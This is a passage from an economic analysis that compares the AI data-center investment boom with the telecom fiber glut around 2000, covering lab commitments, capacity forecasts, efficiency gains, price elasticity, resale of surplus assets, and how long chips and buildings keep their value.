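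AIStockWire lists $441.7 billion of Anthropic's contracts as non-cancelable, including minimum payments that Anthropic owes Google, Amazon and Microsoft whether or not it uses their computers. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no published cancellation terms. Even a binding contract protects the supplier only if the customer can pay, as Lucent found when its young carrier customers could not.

Investors began to worry about OpenAI's ability to pay in October 2026, when the Financial Times reported that its annualized revenue (recent sales projected over a full year) was approaching $50 billion, not the $70 billion people had been quoting. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) explains that investors had raised OpenAI's figure to make it comparable with Anthropic's, which includes sales through cloud partners. OpenAI hadn't lost any business, but CoreWeave's shares fell 8% and Oracle's fell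 6% on the day of the Financial Times report.

The later news is harder to discount. In December, Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* put the company's annualized revenue at about $50 billion in late November, roughly unchanged in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. Two months is a short time, but the company's commitments are almost fifteen times its annual revenue. Spread evenly over ten years, they would come to $73 billion a year, about 50% more than it now takes in. OpenAI therefore has to grow a great deal, or keep raising money from investors, to pay for the capacity its suppliers are building.

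Those suppliers' spending plans depend on the labs too. When Wachter and Wachter estimated that Amazon would spend $285 billion in 2027, they relied partly on commitments by OpenAI and Anthropic to use a combined seven gigawatts of Amazon's own AI chips.

### Building for 2028

Data centers take two or three years to build, by Alderson's estimate, so a company has to order capacity for 2028 long before it knows how much it will sell. Data centers are full today, which shows that companies didn't order too much capacity in 2024 but gives little indication of whether an order several times as large would be too much.

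It also doesn't show that the price will cover the cost. AWS's capex was about $51 billion in the third quarter, according to Fitzgerald, which was more than its revenue. Capex had doubled in a year, while revenue grew 39%. Some gap is normal because construction comes before sales, but Amazon is counting on revenue to catch up. Jassy expects AWS to grow by more than 40% in both 2027 and 2028.

Alderson gives an example of how easily a forecast can miss. If a company expects demand to grow 50-fold in three years and builds for that, but demand grows only 40-fold, it has built 25% too much capacity. It would have overestimated the annual growth factor by less than 8% (3.68 instead of 3.42).

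He doesn't think such a surplus would be a disaster, and on those numbers he is right, because demand growing at the same pace would fill the extra capacity in a little over two months. In telecom, by contrast, potential capacity had outgrown demand 125-fold, so filling it would have taken seven years even if demand had doubled every year.

But Alderson also describes a much larger possible error. He thinks a provider could plausibly need only three or four times its present capacity in three years if companies adopt agents slowly, or 30 to 50 times if agents become common. A company that built for 50-fold growth and got 4-fold would have 12.5 times the capacity it needed, and demand growing at the slower pace would take more than five years to catch up.

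### Efficiency and the WDM problem

Alderson thinks the biggest risk to his argument is a jump in AI efficiency like the one WDM brought to fiber. He is reassured that chips have improved more slowly, by about 40% a year in work per unit of electricity. A new chip that is only somewhat better doesn't make last year's worthless. Still, 40% a year compounds to more than fivefold in five years.

Software is a closer parallel to WDM than better chips are. A more efficient model can get more work out of every chip a company already owns, just as WDM got more capacity out of every fiber strand. A better chip doesn't improve the older ones, though it may lower the price they rent for.

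The condition for a glut is the same in both industries. Starting from a balanced market, surplus capacity builds up when

growth in spending × growth in efficiency > growth in use.

In telecom, miles of fiber, used here as a proxy for spending, grew by a factor of 5 and capacity per mile by a factor of 100, while demand grew by a factor of 4. For AI, Fitzgerald's count shows capex at the four largest builders growing by a factor of 1.84 in a year. Capacity depends on cumulative spending, not just the latest year's, but cumulative spending grows at nearly the same rate. Wachter and Wachter's totals for five companies rise 83%, from $912 billion for 2022–2025 to $1,667 billion with the 2026 forecast included.

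Multiplying 1.84 by 1.4 to account for better chips gives 2.6. One recent measure of growth in use is the traffic that outside developers send to Google's models, which rose 40% in three months to nearly 32 billion tokens a minute (Rijo, 2026, *Gemini app gains 350m users in a year to pass 1bn*). Four such quarters in a row would multiply that traffic by 3.8.

On these numbers, use outgrows capacity unless software increases the work each chip can do by about half in a year. If software doubled that work, capacity would grow 5.2-fold (1.84 × 1.4 × 2) against 3.8-fold growth in use, and companies would end the year with 34% more capacity than they needed. If software increased it by only a quarter, capacity would grow 3.2-fold and the shortage would get worse.

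A doubling is plausible. Meta told investors in October that it expects the cost efficiency of Muse, its personal agent, to improve more than tenfold in the next year. Muse is new and expensive to run, so it probably has more easy savings than most AI products. But if the whole industry matched that improvement, capacity would grow 18-fold. Even token traffic on Bedrock, Amazon's service for accessing AI models, grew slightly less than that in the past year, by nearly 17-fold.

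None of these inputs is exact. The 40% for chips is a gain per unit of electricity, which may differ from the gain per dollar. Tokens are also a poor unit of work, since a large model needs much more computing per token than a small one. If agents are moving customers toward larger models, demand for computing is growing faster than the token counts suggest.

### Will cheaper AI sell enough more of it?

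The usual answer to the efficiency problem is that people will use more AI as it gets cheaper. They surely will, but sellers' revenue grows only if use rises by a larger factor than the price falls. If the price halves, revenue stays the same when use doubles and rises by half when use triples. Economists measure this response with price elasticity, the percentage change in use divided by the percentage change in price. Demand is "elastic" when a price cut raises revenue.

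Growth in use isn't enough to keep a company solvent. Internet traffic kept growing through the telecom bust, but carriers still went bankrupt. A carrier whose traffic doubled while its price per unit of traffic fell by two-thirds would have earned a third less revenue but owed the same interest.

Demand for AI is plausibly more elastic than demand for bandwidth was in 2000. People then had a limited number of hours to spend online, and most had slow modems. A person chatting with an AI model is also limited, by reading speed, but an agent can do most of its work without anyone reading it. When tokens get cheaper, its owner can let it work longer, run several copies at once, or have it try a problem ten ways and keep the best answer.

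AI research could use even more computing, because a lab can almost always think of another experiment. But if the price of computing halves, a lab with a fixed budget will buy twice as much, and its suppliers' revenue won't change. Their revenue rises only if the lab decides the extra experiments are worth a bigger budget and can raise the money.

Amazon's figures are an encouraging sign that revenue can grow even as prices fall. Token use on Bedrock grew nearly 17-fold, while the largest American companies' spending on it grew nearly 7-fold. If all customers' spending grew at that rate, the average price per token fell by about 59%. *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* (Millward, 2026) reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, also said that use of paid credits for agents on GitHub, the company's service for programmers, had more than doubled.

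These figures don't measure elasticity, though. Bedrock added new models from OpenAI and others, so some of its growth may have come from customers who were already buying the same models elsewhere. Agents also became more useful over the year, and companies would have bought more of them even at a constant price. Isolating the effect of price would require data on what customers did when it fell and nothing else changed.

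There is a hint of the opposite effect at the labs. Analysts whose research 中财网 summarized in September attributed the labs' slower revenue growth mainly to supply bottlenecks and to algorithms that had cut costs, and said demand was not weakening. But to the extent that cheaper algorithms did slow revenue growth, customers weren't increasing their use fast enough to make up for the lower price.

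## The case that an overbuild leaves something useful behind

Some commentators argue that even if AI companies build too much, the excess could prove useful later, as the carriers' networks did. Shareholders and lenders lost their money, but the cable stayed in the ground and on the seabed. New owners bought it cheaply and without the old debts, so they could survive on prices that had ruined the builders. Cheap bandwidth then made it easier to offer online video, cloud computing and other services that earned the original investors nothing.

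In his conversation with Kedrosky, Krugman recalled "all this fiber in the ground, which eventually became useful." In *What will an AI crash look like?*, the telecom analyst Vish Nandlall (2026) writes that an AI crash could have a similar result, with huge losses for investors but "cheap assets to power the next phase of growth" for utilities and infrastructure funds. Those buyers presumably want buildings and power equipment more than chips.

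### What the buyers paid

Buyers did get telecom networks cheaply. Caslon's *Boom profile* reports an OECD estimate that between 2000 and 2004 American companies sold more than $30 billion of international networks to foreign buyers for about $4 billion, or 13 cents on the dollar. Some individual sales were even cheaper.

| Network | Cost or earlier value | Sale price | Cents on the dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
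| Tyco's undersea network | about $3 billion | $130 million | 4 |
| Qwest's part of the European network KPNQwest | $1.3 billion | about $50 million | 4 |
| 360networks' transatlantic cable | $850 million | $18 million | 2 |

Tyco's $3 billion comes to $120 million a year when spread evenly over 25 years. The Indian carrier VSNL, which bought the network in 2004, had to recover only about $5 million a year over the same length of time. But a low purchase price didn't guarantee a profit. Alan Mauldin of TeleGeography warned in Le Maistre's *VSNL Buys Tyco's Subsea Network* that undersea networks cost a lot to run and that capacity was selling very cheaply.

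Global Crossing shows how mixed the results could be. Its network had cost about $10 billion, and Singapore Technologies paid $250 million to rescue the company. A Chinese carrier's subsidiary bought many of Global Crossing's Asian assets. The company still had a net loss of $141 million in 2009. In 2011 its old rival Level 3 bought it for $3 billion, including $1.1 billion of debt.

Much of the benefit went abroad. In 2003 the Indian carrier Reliance agreed to buy the cable operator FLAG Telecom for $207 million, according to an announcement carried by SubTel Forum. Reliance and VSNL, another Indian carrier, became two of the three leading sellers of undersea capacity. The OECD economist Sam Paltridge said Wall Street had inadvertently financed "more telecom infrastructure overseas than the World Bank" and similar agencies.

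It's harder to say how much the surplus helped later internet services. WDM would have made bandwidth much cheaper even if no carrier had overbuilt. The glut and the bankruptcies probably made prices fall sooner and further, but they weren't the only cause.

### How much of the surplus anyone used

The common claim that the surplus fiber took at least a decade to use up is plausible for some routes but doubtful in general. Communications of the ACM's *Dark Fiber Is Lighting Up* reported around 2013 that much of the boom-era capacity was still unlit, and that nobody had a clear idea how much. Yet companies installed 19 million miles of fiber in the United States in 2011, the most since 2000. A Level 3 executive explained that the company was building to new places and buildings, where idle fiber between big cities was no help.

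Some of the old fiber did find customers. Wireless companies were leasing dark strands to connect their cell towers, and the share of American academic institutions with a dark-fiber link to their internet provider rose from 29% in 2005 to 47% in 2011. (Some of those links may have been new.)

Odlyzko doubts that reuse was extensive. In November 2023 he wrote in *The rise and fall of the 90's telecom bubble* that his impression, from talking to people in the industry, was that "much of that fiber from around 2000 was never lit." By the time carriers needed more capacity, they could buy better fiber. In at least some cases, though, they reused the empty conduits beside the old fiber. Carriers commonly buried four conduits and pulled fiber through only one, so they could add new cable later without digging.

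He asked the network engineers on the list for solid data, even from a single large carrier, but they offered only anecdotes. One engineer knew of a large city-owned network that was abandoning its old fiber to make room for better fiber. Others thought that old fiber would still do for shorter routes within a city, and that most long-distance fiber should still work with modern equipment.

If Odlyzko is right, the useful thing left behind was the conduit rather than the fiber. A carrier that replaced the fiber could still reuse the conduit and avoid the cost of digging. But a conduit is only valuable on a route where someone wants another cable, so the owner of the twentieth conduit into Chicago would gain little.

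The transatlantic cable TAT-14 was not reused in that way, because there is no spare conduit on the ocean floor. A consortium of established carriers opened it in March 2001 and retired it in December 2020, a month after a newer cable with a landing at the same Danish site entered service. The owners had lit about a third of its listed design capacity, or about 3.2 of 9.4 terabits per second.

That doesn't mean two-thirds of the original investment was wasted. TAT-14 had four pairs of fibers, two of them for backup. With 16 colors per fiber and about 38 gigabits per second per color, the four pairs could carry about 2.5 terabits per second. The owners lit more than that, and the higher design figure probably reflects later equipment. Better optics kept adding capacity to the same fibers faster than the owners needed it, until a new cable was the better choice.

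### What a data center is made of

Kedrosky doesn't think AI spending will leave something useful behind as the fiber boom did, because so much of the money goes into short-lived assets. "These are not railroads," he wrote in the July 2025 post that Willison excerpted. He told Krugman that a data center full of AI chips is like "a warehouse full of bananas" and that equipment makes up 65–70% of the center's cost.

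Microsoft's spending is split similarly. Microsoft (2026) told investors in July that roughly two-thirds of its quarterly capital spending had gone to short-lived assets, mainly processors, and the rest to long-lived ones. Hudson Labs' *Microsoft Extended Server Useful Life From 4 to 6 Years* quotes a company filing that gives servers and network equipment a useful life of two to six years. Fortune (2026) reported that Microsoft has now extended the useful life of its data center buildings from 15 years to 25.

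| Part | Share of cost | Useful life in Microsoft's accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Chips and servers | about two-thirds, including networking | two to six years |
| Networking | included with servers | two to six years |
| Building | about one-third, including power and cooling | 25 years, previously 15 |
| Power connection | included with the building | not listed separately |

The shares are approximate, because Microsoft's capital spending also pays for ordinary cloud computing and varies from quarter to quarter. Transformers and cooling equipment wear out, but the right to draw a few hundred megawatts from the grid has no obvious expiry date and can outlast several generations of chips.

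The 25-year building life is also a management estimate, and it affects both depreciation and which leases count as capital expenditure. A 15-year lease covers the whole life of a building expected to last 15 years but only 60% of the life of one expected to last 25, so some future leases will no longer count. Microsoft's capital expenditure forecast therefore fell from $190 billion to $175 billion, although its planned spending did not change.

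### How long a chip lasts

The dispute over how long chips last began as an argument about profits. Depreciation spreads an asset's cost over its useful life, so a $40,000 chip costs $10,000 a year over four years and $5,000 a year over eight. In late 2025 Michael Burry, the investor known from *The Big Short*, accused the hyperscalers of overstating their chips' useful lives and estimated that they would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028.

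Cooper (2026), in *Hyperscaler depreciation*, is not persuaded. Server lives have grown from three or four years to five or six, but a useful life is how long a particular company expects to use an asset, and companies have different plans. In early 2025 Amazon cut the life of some of its equipment from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta raised most of its server lives to five and a half. Companies that choose too long a life eventually have to correct it. Amazon, for example, took about $920 million of charges on equipment it decided to retire early.

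Kedrosky's case rests partly on chips burning out, but the evidence is against him on this point. He told Krugman that chips used for training run so hot that they fail after about two and a half years on average, and that a data center with 10,000 or 20,000 of them should lose one every three or four hours. That rate closely resembles one from Meta, which recorded 419 unplanned stoppages in 54 days on 16,384 chips, or one every 3.1 hours. But Zeoli (2026) points out in *How Long Does a GPU Last?* that Meta was counting interrupted jobs, not dead chips, and that a restart clears most memory errors.

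Actual replacements are much rarer. At a university supercomputing center, staff replaced 0.36% of their Nvidia A100 chips a year and 0.82% of their newer H100s. These rates are imprecise because they come from only six replacements, but even at the higher rate, a 10,000-chip data center would replace one chip every four or five days. Cloud companies have retired older models seven to nine years after launch, and Zeoli says none did so because the chips had stopped working.

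A chip that still runs may be a poor investment. In *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?*, Rajgopal (2026) distinguishes the question of whether companies spread the cost of chips correctly from whether the chips earn enough to justify buying them. Microsoft's Nadella said in November 2026 that software can keep old hardware productive for longer. That may be true without settling either question. Rajgopal also suggests asking what the same amount of computing would cost today. If that cost fell in line with the 40% annual gain in energy efficiency that Alderson cites, five-year-old capacity would be worth about 19% of its original price, however well it ran.

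### Demand that arrives five years late

The difference between glass and chips is easiest to see with a simple write-off. Under the straight-line method, the share of an asset's value that remains after a delay is

1 − (years of delay ÷ useful life).

If customers arrive five years late, fiber with a 25-year life keeps 80% of its value under straight-line depreciation, while a server with a six-year life keeps about 17%. A data center that is two-thirds servers and one-third building and power equipment by cost keeps about 38%, assuming the building and power equipment also last 25 years.

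| Delay | Six-year server | 25-year glass or building | Whole data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 67% | 92% | 75% |
| 3 years | 50% | 88% | 63% |
| 5 years | 17% | 80% | 38% |

Alderson expects any AI surplus to cause two or three years of financial pain before demand catches up. In that time, a data center would keep well over half its value.

These are book values, and an idle chip can lose more than that because it earns the most in its early years. In Zeoli's example, an H100 bought for $40,000 in 2023 earns about $101,000 over six years after running costs, based on actual rents for the first three years and a recent contract price for the rest. Half of that comes in the first two years and about $12,000 in the sixth. An owner who had to wait five years for a customer would miss 88% of the six-year income, though the chip might run for a few years beyond the sixth.

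Comparing fiber with servers is unfair to AI, however, because 72% of communications companies' capital spending in the 1998 government survey also went on electronics. If that equipment also lasted six years and everything else lasted 25, telecom investment as a whole would have kept about 34% of its value after five years, slightly less than a data center. The six-year life is an assumption, and the survey covered local telephone companies as well as the long-haul builders. Still, the comparison should be between telecom's fiber and conduit and AI's buildings and power, with electronics treated as short-lived in both industries.

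Telecom did have an advantage in that most of its surplus fiber had no electronics attached that could go out of date. A carrier could bury a strand and wait for a customer before buying the equipment to light it. The equivalent in AI is an empty building with power and cooling, which the industry calls a powered shell. If a company has already filled the building with chips, its surplus will go out of date sooner.

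### Old chips and empty shells

Companies can keep some of that choice. Alderson puts the wait for chips at six to twelve months, much shorter than the wait for the data center itself, so a builder that sees demand weakening can finish the shell and delay buying the chips. Millward reported that Microsoft's Hood said in 2025 that the company was matching its short-lived assets to the length of customers' contracts to reduce the risk of overinvesting.

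Kedrosky points out that even if the next owner gets a powered shell (the walls, cooling and electricity supply) for free, they still have to pay for the chips, which are 60–70% of the cost. But buyers of dark fiber also had to buy the electronics to light it, and a free shell would still save the next owner about a third of the price of a new data center and possibly years of waiting for power.

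Those years may be worth more than the building. Hood also said that Microsoft had been short of space and power, not processors. But sites are scarce because demand is high, and a bust would make them easier to find. Kedrosky said the utility AEP was already trying to resell 700 megawatts it had secured for data centers that didn't come. Shells can become outdated too. A leading Nvidia chip drew 300 watts in 2017 and 1,000 to 1,200 in 2024, and the newer ones need liquid cooling, so owners would have to refit most air-cooled buildings to use them.

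Owners can move installed chips to lower-paying work. The A100, launched in 2020, still rents for 25–40% of its original price, and in August 2026 CoreWeave signed a contract for A100s that runs until 2029. Zeoli estimates that running one costs about $0.40 an hour, so rents would have to fall by a further 61–75% before owners had reason to switch them off. However, the A100 has aged during a shortage. In a glut, it would have to compete with idle chips that do more work for the same electricity, and its rent could fall much faster.

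### Who gains and who pays

An investment can be terrible for its owners and still benefit others. When VSNL bought Tyco's network for 4 cents on the dollar, the sale transferred wealth rather than creating it. Tyco's shareholders had already paid for the cable, and VSNL and its customers got to use it. Prices below cost also transfer money from investors to users.

The waste is the labor and materials that went into cable nobody used. To justify them, the benefits must exceed what the network cost to build, not what its second owner paid for it. The benefits must also make up for the delay. At an interest rate of 7%, chosen for illustration, if all the benefits of a $3 billion network arrive ten years later, they must total about $5.9 billion to break even. Kedrosky calls the assurance that these things always work themselves out "a really patronizing approach to the problem", given how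 much companies are spending and borrowing.

A fair test also compares building early with building later. People who used cheap bandwidth in 2003 gained something they would otherwise have lacked, which counts in favor of the boom. Fiber that carriers first lit in 2012 counts for less, because they could have laid better fiber in 2011. If Odlyzko's impression is right, many carriers never lit the old strands at all. The case for waiting is stronger for AI chips, since the same computing could cost about a fifth as much in five years. To be worth its price, an early chip therefore has to provide most of its benefit, to its owner or to the public, before cheaper ones arrive.
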